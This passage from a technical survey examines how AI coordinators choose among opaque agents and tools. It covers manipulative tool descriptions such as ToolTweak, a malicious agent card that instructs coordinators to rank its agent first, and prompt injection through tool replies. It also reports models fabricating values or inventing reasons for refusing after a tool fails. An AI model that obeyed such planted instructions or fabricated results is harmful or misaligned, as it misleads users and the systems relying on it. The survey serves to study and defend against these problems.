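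Wang separated numeric limits from other obstacles only after seeing the data, and both models are small. The results are also provisional until independent raters check the praise for hidden factual claims. But the errors were most common where the model had to convert units or notice a small shortfall, which is a plausible pattern.

### Bias without manipulation

Models also choose some listings more often than others when nobody has optimised the listings for them. In *BIASBUSTERS*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected ten groups of five web services with the same function, such as weather forecasting or language detection. They wrote 100 requests for each group and ran each request five times, rotating the list so that every service came first once.

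Their measure of bias is the total variation distance from an equal split. If a model chooses service i with frequency Pᵢ and there are K services, then

δ = ½ Σᵢ |Pᵢ − 1/K|.

Suppose a model chooses one of five services 60% of the time and the others 10% each. Then δ = ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.4, so 40% of the choices would have to move to make the split equal. The maximum for five services is 0.8. With 500 runs per group, a model that chose at random would score about 0.04.

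The seven models scored between 0.25 and 0.37 for bias between services. Blankenstein and colleagues applied the same formula to positions in the list and found values from 0.17 to 0.50. When a model had no clear preference among the services, its choice depended more on their order. Most of the newer models also favoured the same services, so using several models would not spread demand evenly across services.

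The best predictor of a model's choice was how closely a service's description resembled the request, but a regression on this and six other features explained less than 40% of the variation. Promotional words had little relation to the choices. This does not contradict the experiments with added praise, because there were only 50 services and their ordinary descriptions may have varied little in how promotional they were. Replacing the descriptions with random characters did not spread the choices more evenly among the services.

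Some of a model's preferences among tools come from its training. After Blankenstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens of text about one language-detection service, the share of the model's calls that went to that service rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. A provider that many web pages mention may therefore have an advantage that does not appear in its description.

### What the defences achieve

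Sneh and colleagues tried having the coordinator rewrite every description in neutral language before choosing. The table gives the average percentage of calls that a promoted tool received. "Fixed claims" are a few standard promotional sentences, and "optimised" text comes from ToolTweak. In the last column, ToolTweak could adapt to the rewriting.

| Model | No promotion | Fixed claims | Fixed, rewritten | Optimised | Optimised, rewritten | Optimised, adapted |
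|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.1 | 68.6 | 30.2 | 81.6 | 48.6 | 59.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.8 | 56.1 | 21.3 | 48.6 | 30.1 | 37.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 18.9 | 76.4 | 37.5 | 73.6 | 63.3 | 67.9 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9 | 89.4 | 22.7 | 50.7 | 32.7 | 44.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 38.1 | 20.4 | 33.9 | 27.2 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9 | 61.2 | 32.7 | 45.9 | 34.3 | 46.7 |

The fixed claims worked better than the optimised text on five of the six models, but rewriting the descriptions removed most of their effect. Rewriting was much less effective against the optimised text, and with Llama and Qwen the adapted attack did as well as it had without any defence. One likely reason is that the defence left the names unchanged.

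Filtering out odd-looking text did not work. Sneh and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. The manipulated descriptions had lower perplexity on average than the originals, and the two distributions overlapped almost completely. The paper's abstract nevertheless lists perplexity filtering among the defences that reduce bias. Combining perplexity with length separated the two groups better, but such a filter could also reject honest providers with long descriptions.

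In Wang's exploratory tests on consumer services, a "Sponsored" label lowered the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 points for four of five models, but made almost no difference for DeepSeek-V3. A warning in the coordinator's instructions that some tools were commercial partners affected only Claude, by 12 points.

Changing the listing itself helped more. Wang moved capabilities and limits out of the prose into separate fields. The table shows how often nano chose the tool that could do the job when the other tool's numeric limit was too low.

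| Listing | Without praise (%) | With praise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 84 | 49 |
| Separate fields | 88 | 75 |

The fields mainly reduced the effect of praise, since nano could already compare the numbers fairly well when they were given in plain prose. For mini, the fields helped only once the sales text was removed. Wang recommends that registries display limits as fields, hide sales text from models and randomise the order of listings. The fields would still need checking, because a provider can put a false number in a field as easily as in a sentence.

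Blankenstein and colleagues removed most of the bias by having a small model identify the services that can handle a request, then having software pick one of them at random. This reduced GPT-4.1-mini's combined bias from 0.38 to 0.09. On a test with eight candidates per request, the small model almost never included an unsuitable service, though it missed 11% of the suitable ones.

An equal split is fair if the services are equally good, but Blankenstein and colleagues judged equivalence by what the services offered, not by how often they were right. If one of five agents is right 90% of the time and the others 60%, random choice is right 66% of the time, while a coordinator that had learned to use the best agent would be right 90% of the time. The small model also reads the same descriptions and has no way to detect a false claim of ability. With random choice, a provider could also be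 chosen more often by listing one agent several times under different names.

### The market for lemons

Providers have good reason to praise their agents even when everyone else does. Wang estimates that the four kinds of praise together multiply the odds that nano chooses a tool by about 23. If two tools are otherwise equal and only one provider adds praise, it gets 23/24 of the calls, or 96%, and its competitor gets 4%. Adding praise therefore raises a provider's share by 46 percentage points, from 50% to 96% if the competitor doesn't use it and from 4% to 50% if the competitor does. That gain is 92% of a fair share, so praise is worth adding unless it costs more than that much traffic is worth. The providers are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each has reason to add praise but both are back at 50% when they do.

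Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, argues that the damage also drives out reliable agents. The argument comes from a 1970 paper by the economist George Akerlof, who explained how a used-car market may end up with mostly bad cars ("lemons" in American slang) when buyers cannot recognise them. Applied to agents, the argument has four steps. The numbers below are from Mittal's simulation, in which a reliable agent is right 92% of the time and a poor one 55%.

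1. **Quality is hidden.** The coordinator sees an advertised skill but not the agent's true reliability. If half the agents are reliable, the best estimate for any of them is 0.5 × 92% + 0.5 × 55% = 73.5%.
2. **Claims are free.** Suppose one form of words earned more trust than another. Poor providers could adopt it at no cost, and it would stop distinguishing anyone.
3. **Reliability earns no reward.** A provider who pays for a better model or more careful testing is still treated as 73.5% reliable. The expense brings no extra calls and no higher price.
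4. **Good providers withdraw.** They stop paying for quality, or leave if they can earn more elsewhere. The average falls, which lowers what coordinators will pay, until only agents that are right 55% of the time remain.

The loss is greater when a task needs several calls. If errors are independent, a chain of five calls succeeds about 66% of the time with the reliable agents (0.92⁵) and 5% with the poor ones (0.55⁵).

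This can happen without anyone lying. Mittal is mainly concerned with silent failures in fluent, confident replies. An agent that is a language model may overrate its abilities, and its provider may believe the description.

### Three remedies and what they must cost

Mittal proposes a layer of software above MCP and A2A with three parts.

A provider would support each skill it lists with an estimated reliability, the test behind that estimate, the number of samples and the date. One example in the paper is an agent that uses version 3.2 of its model to summarise indemnification clauses, with a reliability of about 0.91, or less on texts beyond about 8,000 tokens. The claim expires after thirty days. A provider could invent a number as easily as it could praise itself, so the claim's value depends on evidence that others can reproduce.

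**Tests and attestation.** Before trusting an agent with real work, a coordinator can give it a task whose answer the coordinator already knows. To avoid duplicated work, an independent party can run the tests once and publish a signed record. Mittal wants this party to act as a notary rather than a judge, with a public record that lets anyone rerun the tests. Rerunning them would expose invented results but not a biased choice of questions, and it would not work for private test sets.

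**Reputation.** Coordinators would record and share how an agent's answers turned out. Faghih and colleagues also recommend records of past use, collected by a trusted third party or a decentralised system. Earlier records would no longer count as evidence if the agent's model changed, and models do change without notice. Blankenstein and colleagues had to repeat their DeepSeek runs because the company had updated the model behind the same address during the study.

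These remedies work only if overclaiming costs more than it gains. Let g be the extra income from being considered reliable. A reliable provider pays c_H to earn a credential, such as a passed test, and a poor provider has to pay an additional amount c to obtain the same one. The credential separates the two if

c_H ≤ g < c_H + c.

The left side of the condition makes the credential worthwhile for the reliable provider, and the right side makes it a loss for the poor one. Suppose recognition is worth $600 a month. If the credential costs a reliable provider $100 and a poor one $900, only the reliable provider will get it. If the poor provider's cost drops to $300, both will get it, and if the reliable provider's cost rises to $700, neither will. When c_H is zero, the condition becomes c > g.

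A low-quality provider of an opaque agent may be able to do well on tests at little cost. If it can recognise test questions, it can answer them with an expensive model and everything else with a cheap one. Tests therefore have to look like ordinary calls.

Reputation can supply part of the cost. Let p be the chance in each period that coordinators detect an overclaim, and let δ be the weight a provider gives to income one period later. Mittal estimates the future income at risk as roughly

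δ / (1 − δ) × p × g.

For a patient provider with δ = 0.95, this is 19 × p × g, which exceeds g once p is above about 5%. For a provider that expects to close soon and has δ = 0.5, it is p × g, which cannot exceed g, so the threat is never enough by itself. The threat also fails if a provider can return under a new name.

The condition applies to providers who know that their agents are poor. In Mittal's formal model, every provider knows its own quality, although the paper elsewhere stresses that providers can be sincerely mistaken. A provider who wrongly believes its agent is good would not be deterred, but a good test could still show that the agent is poor.

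### How well the premises hold

Mittal reports no measurements of a real market. The simulation contains no language models, and its reliabilities are fixed in advance. Overclaiming collapses exactly when c exceeds g, as the proofs require, so the simulation illustrates the argument but doesn't test it.

The claim that quality is hidden is weakest when a buyer uses the same agent repeatedly. A company that sends an agent a hundred calls a week can keep its own record, and the earlier calculation showed that even 20 questions with known answers can rule out a poor agent. Mittal treats such records as part of the remedy, so buyers in the market without the remedy never learn from experience. Some coordinators already work without agents' claims about themselves. Nielsen and colleagues' Conductor was given only numbers to identify its agents, and it learned from final answers which ones to use.

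How hard it is to judge the quality of an agent's work also depends on the task. A coordinator can easily test code by running it, or check a solution to an equation by substituting it in. But checking a summary of a contract may take as much work as writing it, and a mistake may go unnoticed for months.

The premise that agents can claim anything without consequence is weaker for known brands, because a large company with an unreliable agent risks losing customers for its other products. This makes its description somewhat more credible, but only if the coordinator can verify the company's identity. Faghih and colleagues found that merely mentioning a famous company or person in a tool's description raised GPT-4.1's use of the tool by 9% to 44%.

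Good providers may also have reasons to stay. In Mittal's own analysis, a reliable provider stays in the market if the average price is at least what it could earn elsewhere. A company that built a service for human customers will probably keep improving it for them, and answering calls from coordinators may add little to its costs.

Real coordinators, though, are worse off than Mittal's in one respect. The buyers in the formal model are rational and ignore claims that anyone could make. Wang's experiments show that language models favor tools that make such claims, sometimes even when the tool cannot do the job. A poor provider can then be chosen over a reliable one that describes itself modestly. The lemons argument is therefore most convincing for occasional calls to little-known agents whose answers are hard to check.

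### What a signature on an agent card proves

A coordinator that relies on a provider's name needs to know that the name is genuine. A2A lets providers sign their agent cards, the files in which agents describe their skills, but does not require it. If a client trusts the provider's key, a valid signature shows that the provider published the card and that nobody has altered it since. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) points out that a signature does not show that the card's claims are true or that its text is harmless. A properly signed card can exaggerate an agent's accuracy and, like a reply, can contain instructions aimed at the coordinator.

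They treat the card as a trust boundary because an outsider's text enters the coordinator's context before any call. They divide the possible manipulations into ten types with three aims: influencing the choice of agent, misrepresenting its abilities and avoiding detection. An example of misrepresentation is a set of skills that look harmless separately but together give an agent more power than the user intended.

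A survey of 36.1 million web domains found 310 valid agent cards. Two people labelled each card independently and agreed on 96.8% of them. After discussion, they classed 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The description in the malicious card, which was for a cryptocurrency analysis agent, included an instruction to make that agent the top recommendation. The labels cover only the text of the cards, since nobody tested whether the agents had the skills they advertised. The count also misses agents listed only in private registries.

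Guirao Aguilera and colleagues propose SecCard, which checks a card before the coordinator reads it. SecCard confirms that the required fields are present, uses fixed rules to find warning signs such as hidden characters or suspicious addresses, and uses a separate language model to assess the card's meaning. This model has no tools or memory, which limits the harm if text in the card manipulates its output.

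Detection depends heavily on the judging model. On the real cards, GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious ones and 14 of the 282 benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but also flagged 46% of the benign cards. In another test, the researchers inserted each type of manipulation into 60 benign cards. GPT-5.5 detected 97.0% of the 600 altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals. On 260 fully synthetic cards, detection rates ranged from 25.8% for Mistral Nemo to 92.3% for GPT-5.5.

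These tests did not include attackers who revise a card until it passes. Sneh and colleagues' attack regained much of its effect once it could adapt to the defence, so the detection rates may be lower in practice. SecCard also checks only the text, so it can detect that a weather agent offers cryptocurrency transfers, but not that a plausible contract-review agent confuses the parties.

Lotfi and colleagues looked for weaknesses in the A2A specification itself. They used language models to convert its text into a formal model with 37 states and 76 transitions, searched this for possible attacks, and had experts review the candidates. Eleven gaps remained, and all of them persist even if every participant follows the specification and uses its optional protections. Two concern the choice of an agent:

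- **Skill claims without proof.** An agent can advertise a false skill, receive confidential data for the task and return an invented result without breaking any rule.
- **Trust in signing keys.** A signature is only as good as the client's reason for trusting the key. If a client accepts a key from an address that the card supplies, an impostor can sign a card with its own key.

Lotfi and colleagues propose backing up skill claims with signed statements from third parties that link a skill to a particular agent, key and period of validity. Clients would get the third parties' keys from a list they already trust, never from the card, and would require such a statement before delegating sensitive tasks. Like Mittal's attestation, these statements do not guarantee how the agent will behave in later calls.

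The two gaps that Lotfi and colleagues consider most severe arise after a client has chosen an agent. One lets a client enter another client's conversation if it knows the conversation's identifier, and they propose giving each conversation an owner. The other arises when agents pass work along a chain, because later agents cannot tell who made the original request. They would attach a signed record of the chain to each request and restrict credentials so that intermediaries cannot reuse them. They built formal models of these two gaps and of the unproven skill claims. In each model, the attack succeeded under the current rules and failed with the proposed fix. They have reported the two most severe gaps to A2A's maintainers and are working with them on changes to the specification.

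## What is sent to an opaque agent and what comes back

A signature on an agent card can show who published the card, but not whether the agent's next reply will be correct. Mittal lists the ways a call can go wrong, some more visible to the caller than others.

| Fault | What happens | Can the caller see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | The agent does not respond | Yes |
| Timeout | The reply comes too late or never | Yes |
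| Refusal | The agent declines the task | If the agent reports it honestly |
| Partial result | Part of the answer is missing | Only if the agent points it out |
| Confident error | The reply is fluent, well formed and wrong | No |
| Drift | The agent's reliability changes but its description does not | No |

Setting a time limit and retrying handles most crashes and timeouts. Confident errors are harder to handle because neither MCP nor A2A has a field that would reveal them. A partial result is also a silent failure if the agent presents it as complete. *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents, distinguishes several kinds of wrong value, including a nearly identical item in place of the right one, a shifted number and outdated information.

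Such failures are easy to find in real tools. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) examined 15 biological databases and similar resources that language models can call through a collection named ToolUniverse. The researchers confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases. Of these, 52 were in a resource's programming interface and 25 were in the wrapper, the code that presents the interface to a model as a tool. One interface left out the organism that a biological model describes, although the resource's website displayed it. The agent generally reported obvious problems such as a failed authorisation, but often passed on a possibly cut-off list without a warning. The researchers built the tests around problems they already suspected, so the 91 cases do not give a failure rate for ordinary use.

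### How errors combine

In one of Mittal's examples, a planning agent that reviews contracts asks agent A to extract the obligations. A has B summarise the clauses, and B has C resolve the cross-references. Each agent is right 85% of the time. If their errors are independent and no agent repairs another's mistake, the whole chain is right with probability

0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.61.

For the chain to be right 85% of the time, each agent would have to be right about 95% of the time.

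The result depends heavily on the agents failing independently. The chain is right 85% of the time if all three agents fail on the same contracts, but only 55% of the time if their failures never overlap.

Overlap has the opposite effect when the agents vote. Suppose three agents answer the same question and the majority wins. With independent errors, the majority is right with probability

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 ≈ 0.94.

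If the agents always fail together, the vote is right 85% of the time and the two extra calls are wasted.

### Votes among agents that make the same mistakes

Mittal argues that agents with the same training data and prompts tend to fail on the same inputs. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes in two large collections of multiple-choice answers. In one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. In the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. Shared training data is a plausible reason why unrelated models fail alike, but Kim and colleagues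 did not measure it directly.

A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between the models. A caller who consults opaque agents from two providers may therefore be paying for the same model twice.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much information a panel of models really contains. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If k is the number of models and φ the average correlation between their errors, the effective number of independent votes is

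k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, this is 9 / 4.128, or about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, while a simulation with independent errors predicted about 94%. The correct answers were the majority opinions of 100 people, who often disagreed, so the overlap may be smaller on questions with a definite answer.

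The problem also appears in law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. In three of the four tests below, taking the majority answer was worse than using the best model alone.

| Test | Models | Best single model (%) | Majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law | 15 | 90.5 | 84.3 |
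| Sentence pairs, first set | 9 | 71.8 | 72.0 |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 9 | 84.2 | 77.7 |
| Choice of explanation | 9 | 91.2 | 88.7 |

The comparison slightly favors the best single model, since a user has to know in advance which model that is. But for 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the correct answer, so voting discarded some correct answers.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives an upper limit for any method that picks one of the agents' answers. If all the agents are wrong on a share β of the questions, no such method can be right on more than 1 − β. All 67 models Chen tested failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), so the limit for that set is 94.8%.

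The correlation between pairs of agents does not determine β. Here are two invented sets of results for agents A, B and C on four questions:

| Question | Wrong in set 1 | Wrong in set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | none |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both sets, each agent is wrong on two questions and each pair is wrong together on one, so the pairwise correlations are identical. In set 1, all three agents fail on question 1, so choosing among their answers can score at most 75%. In set 2, a perfect chooser would score 100%. A majority vote would score 75% in set 1 but only 25% in set 2, so it can do badly even when the limit is high.

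Choosing the right agent for each question is also hard. In Chen's test with 15 models, the best model scored 92.3%, and a perfect choice of model for each question would have scored 96.7%. GPT-5-mini, given each question and a summary of every model's strengths, chose the best overall model every time, so it did no better than using that model alone.

Different models can also make errors on the same questions because they rely on the same evidence. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) used three models, each about 82% accurate, to decide how real events had turned out. Their errors were correlated at 0.53 to 0.69, typically because the retrieved evidence was incomplete or misleading. Asking one model several times helps even less. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026),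 the median correlation between repeated answers was 1.00, and taking the majority of three answers reduced the average loss by only 0.001.

Agents that differ more can still correct one another. Gan and colleagues used X-ray tools with different architectures and training data, and each tool recognised some cases that the others missed. A coordinator trained to overrule a wrong majority can therefore do better than a fixed vote.

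### What coordinators do with a bad reply

A coordinator may still notice that a reply is wrong. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) tested this by giving five models 300 arithmetic problems, each with a result from a broken calculator. The result had a changed digit, the wrong size or the wrong sign. For (2 + 3) × 5, the calculator might return 21, 205 or −25. The models often copied the wrong result and invented a justification for it, and their accuracy was up to 47 points lower than without a calculator. When GPT-3.5 reasoned first, a warning that the tool could be wrong raised its accuracy from 46% to 81%. GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 86% to 89%, since it already caught most of the errors.

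These models could do the arithmetic themselves. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) instead asked for facts that only a tool could supply, such as the balance of an invented bank account. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to call the tool, which always returned something unusable. The researchers counted an answer as dishonest if it presented a value without a warning, or declined for a false reason such as an invented privacy policy. The table shows the results for 688 questions with an ordinary business prompt.

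| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Server error, flagged as an error | 0.0 |
| Timeout, flagged as an error | 0.0 |
| "OK" with a result cut off before the value | 3.5 |
| "OK" with an empty result | 8.1 |
| "OK" with the required field missing | 14.0 |
| "OK" with outdated or unavailable data | 18.6 |
| "OK" with corrupted characters | 23.3 |
| "OK" with the value redacted | 45.3 |

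Responses were completely honest with the flag and often fabricated without it. The highest figures may overstate the harm, though, because repeating the unusable text also counted as fabrication. A user who reads that a balance is "[REDACTED]" is less likely to be misled than one who reads an invented sum.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) introduced faults in the middle of longer tasks, such as booking travel or managing files. Six models attempted 24 tasks in 1,920 trials. They treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials after an explicit error, and in 58.8% when the tool returned a plausible but wrong value. They reported problems in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked normally, so some of the 58.8% probably came from general caution rather than spotting the error.

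Agents detected the three kinds of explicit error at almost identical rates, although the errors required different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents react more to the error message than to the content of a reply. The detection rate was 9.3 points lower for models with extended reasoning than for their ordinary counterparts. The models with extended reasoning changed their next action more often but did not recover more often.

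Noticing a fault is only the first step. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, built ToolMaze, a set of 400 tasks in which a tool fails at a chosen point. The failure may be explicit, or silent, such as a negative number of items in stock. It may affect one call or last for the rest of the task. A model recovers if it tries again, finds another route or sensibly gives up when there is none. With a prompt that warned of failures and suggested these responses, nine models had the following average recovery rates, in per cent:

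| | Explicit failure | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| One call affected | 81.4 | 27.7 |
| Tool keeps failing | 38.1 | 17.6 |

Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.0% of the tasks when nothing failed and 5.75% when one call failed silently. With the warning, it completed 27.75% of the tasks when one call failed silently. Among the six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points on tasks without failures but only 4.9 points in recovery. Results from six models of different families are weak evidence for a general law, but they give no reason to expect size alone to solve the problem.

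A value can also be wrong without looking odd. In Tao and Yin's *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), one task is to find the shop with the highest revenue. The tool returns the right amount, $450,000, but attaches it to the wrong shop. Checking whether the amount is reasonable cannot reveal the swap, although the original table is still available. Such changes lowered GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on 118 tasks by 26 to 39 points, depending on the software that ran the model.

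### Which remedies work

Models report failures honestly when the failures are flagged, so Sethi and colleagues gave the model a way to flag them itself. They instructed it to write a status line, "OK" or "FAILED", before answering, and to choose "FAILED" if the tool had returned no usable value. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. An instruction to verify the result, without a named failure state, reduced them only to 6.5%. None of the nine software frameworks they examined told models what to do when a tool fails.

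The status line adds little overhead and works with any opaque agent, but it helps only when the model can recognise that a reply is unusable. A wrong temperature in the right format would probably still pass as "OK". Because every reply in the benchmark was unusable, the results do not show how often the instruction would make a model reject a usable one.

Asking a model in general terms to be careful is less reliable. In Kraishan's experiment, two models told to check each result still detected only about 60% of silent faults. The warning from Sun and colleagues worked much better, but their models had only one calculation to check, while Kraishan's had to notice a fault in the middle of a longer plan.

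Software can do some of the checking instead. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) derives rules from earlier successful calls, such as that a price is always positive. When a reply breaks a rule, the software passes it to the model with a warning and a list of alternative tools. On 80 difficult ToolMaze tasks, this raised the average completion rate of four models from 10.9% to 28.1%. In a separate test, the rules caught 79.6% of silent faults and wrongly flagged 1.4% of good replies.

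A warning without the list of alternatives brought no measurable gain. The rules also work less well on unfamiliar faults. On faults taken from a published account of real incidents, detection outside the learned rules fell to 46% and completion did not improve. The method doesn't need access to the agent's internals, but it does need earlier replies known to be good.

Trying again is a surprisingly strong remedy when the fault is temporary. Tao and Yin compared four procedures using Claude Haiku 4.5, with only the first relevant reply corrupted:

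| Procedure | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 89 |
| Second attempt at verifying the first answer | 90 |
| The same, with a checklist in both attempts | 97 |
| Two ordinary attempts, keeping the second answer | 100 |

The plain second attempt did best because it started over and could get clean data, but it took about twice as long. In another test, both fresh attempts and reviews were right at least 47 times out of 48 when the new data was clean, and were never right when all the relevant data was corrupted.

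Retrying is little use when an agent is consistently wrong. When Tao and Yin allowed later replies to be corrupted too, they found 101 cases where a model checked a wrong answer and still adopted it. In 78 of them, every relevant check had returned corrupted data. A cross-check needs a source that does not share the fault, but two opaque agents may share a database or a model without the caller knowing.

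The remaining remedy is to train the coordinator on failures. *PALADIN* (2025) did this with about 50,000 trajectories, 80% of them rich in examples of recovery. Kraishan reports that this raised the recovery rate from 23.75% to 89.86%. But most of the errors in PALADIN's training data were calls that failed to execute, so the result is better evidence that training helps a model handle failures it can recognise than that it teaches a model to doubt a plausible number.

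### Replies that carry instructions

Tao and Yin's corrupted replies contain false data but no instructions. A reply can also contain text that reads as an instruction to the coordinator, such as a request to ignore the user's task or to send information somewhere else. This is called prompt injection. It can happen even if the agent's owner isn't hostile. For example, a search engine may return a web page whose author wrote the instruction.

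The calling loop creates this exposure because it puts the agent's reply in the same context as the user's request. Markers show which part came from a tool, and developers train models to give that part less authority, but nothing in the loop enforces this learned behavior. In a conventional database, a program can send a command and a customer's name through separate channels, so the database never executes the name. A language model has no such separation. It also can't ignore everything in a reply that resembles an instruction, since a useful error message may contain one, such as to supply a date in another format.

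The failure rates in the previous experiments do not measure this danger. Tao and Yin distinguish their corrupted data from prompt injection, and Panthi and Abdelfattah exclude hostile tools. The detection rates for manipulated agent cards do not predict it either, because an attacker can keep revising a reply until it evades detection. If an attacker sent 100 hostile replies and a filter had an independent 99% chance of catching each one, at least one would still get through in 63% of cases.

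Limited permissions reduce what a successful injection can do. To leak a private file, a manipulated coordinator needs access to the file and a way to send it out. A coordinator that compares hotel reviews needs neither the user's files nor the ability to send email, so the surrounding software can withhold both. The software can also require the user's approval for actions that cannot be undone, such as payments. These limits hold even if the coordinator is completely deceived, as long as they are enforced by the software and not only by instructions in the prompt. They do not stop a hostile review from changing which hotel the coordinator recommends.

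A stricter design keeps replies from determining later actions. In the Kill Bill example, the coordinator can write both calls before any reply arrives, and the software can then run them, inserting the first reply at #1. An instruction in that reply cannot add a third call or redirect the second. The reply can still give a wrong name, or influence the table agent if that agent is itself a language model. The software can reduce this risk by accepting only a short name at #1. If a longer text needs interpreting, a separate model without tools can read it and return a value in a fixed format.

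This protection makes the coordinator less flexible. Liu and colleagues' experiments with milestones showed that a coordinator that plans a long task entirely in advance does worse than one that can adjust to each result. Nielsen and colleagues' Conductor already writes its full plan first, so replies cannot change which agents it calls. But its agents read one another's replies, so an injected instruction could still influence them.

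### What a call discloses

Calls also give information to whoever runs the tool. One of Sethi and colleagues' test questions asks for a patient's latest haemoglobin value. If the tool belonged to an outside company, the call alone would reveal that this person is a patient and has had a blood test. Getting a contract summarised means sending the contract itself, and a badly designed coordinator may also send the rest of the conversation.

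The caller cannot see what happens to this text afterwards. A provider may delete it, store it, train on it or pass it to another agent. Even a simple arrangement can involve several companies. Chen reached the 67 models through OpenRouter, which forwards calls to many providers. Chen could add up the costs on that account but could not check them against each provider's records.

Training does little to discourage disclosure unless the reward includes it. ToolMaze and Tao and Yin's tests score answers and recovery, so a coordinator that sent a customer's whole file with every call would lose no points. The earlier rule, which compares a call's utility u with its price c, can include the risk. If d is the expected harm from disclosure, calling is better when

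E[u] > c + d.

Suppose a call raises the expected score by 0.3 and costs 0.05, with a 1% chance of a leak as harmful as 50 wrong answers. The expected harm from a leak, d, is then 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, which exceeds the net gain of 0.25, so the coordinator should not make the call. For an opaque agent, the 1% is a guess, because the coordinator cannot learn how a provider stores data by testing the agent on questions with known answers.

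Some remedies for wrong replies increase disclosure, because every cross-check sends the question to another provider. If each of three providers independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 3%. Kohli's panel would send each item to models from seven families to get about two independent votes. That much disclosure may be justified for public text, but hardly for medical records.

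Before calling an agent, software can limit disclosure by replacing names and account numbers with codes, sending only the fields the agent needs, and blocking agents that are not on an approved list. Codes are not always enough, because an unusual set of symptoms or contract terms can identify someone without a name. Splitting a task also limits disclosure if each agent receives only its own part. The Conductor's access lists could serve this purpose, since they determine which earlier replies each agent sees, but the Conductor is not rewarded for keeping them short.

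### Who answers for the harm

Suppose the three-agent contract review leaves out an obligation and the customer loses money. The company that sold the review is usually the first party the customer can hold responsible, because it made the promise and chose the agents. It can't easily blame its software. In 2024, a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its website chatbot had misinformed, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

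Whether the company can recover the money from a provider depends mainly on their contract and on evidence of what went wrong. The customer may have no contract with the providers of agents B and C, and the company may not know that A called those agents. Product liability can extend to providers further down the chain. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and can also make the producers of defective components liable. But it covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data, not purely financial losses, so it would not help this customer.

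Singh and colleagues' audit shows why blame is hard to divide even when the facts are known. Most of the failures began in an interface or wrapper, but a missing field became harmful only when the agent treated the result as complete. The interface's owner could have disclosed the limit, the wrapper's developer could have passed on a warning, and the agent's operator could have checked the result, so responsibility may reasonably fall on more than one of them.

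Providers and callers can settle part of this in advance. Mittal suggests that an agent could stake money or reputation on its claims and lose it after a confirmed error, and that those who certify agents could post a bond to compensate callers they mislead. Lotfi and colleagues' signed record of a delegation chain would show which agents passed on the request. Neither proposal identifies the agent whose reply caused the loss, and someone would have to do so before a stake or a contract could pay out.

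## Measuring a system whose parts cannot be inspected

Even when a system has clearly failed a task, it is hard to find the agent whose reply caused the failure, and successes are just as hard to trace. The final score, which is the share of tasks answered correctly, depends on the coordinator, the agents and the test questions. When the agents are opaque, a researcher can separate these influences only by changing one and measuring again.

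### Who did the work

A coordinator that forwards every question to one strong agent will score as well as that agent. Five comparisons help show whether a coordinator does more than forward questions this way.

| Comparison | What a clear lead over it rules out |
|---|---|
| Coordinator without agents | The coordinator already knew the answers |
| A random agent for each question | Any choice of agent would have done as well |
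| Best single agent | One strong agent did all the work |
| Best single agent with the same spending | The gain came from extra attempts or longer replies |
| Untrained coordinator with the same agents | Training added nothing |

Su and colleagues report that the small model from which Orchestrator-8B was trained correctly answered 3.2% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam without any tools. Orchestrator-8B, the trained coordinator, scored 34 points higher, but only two points above GPT-5 with basic tools. Most of the 34-point gain comes from access to the agents rather than from training. Su and colleagues' main comparison does not include a baseline that chooses at random.

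Evaluators should choose the best single agent using questions that are not in the test. If several agents are about equally good, the one with the highest test score got it partly by luck, so the coordinator would be compared against an inflated score.

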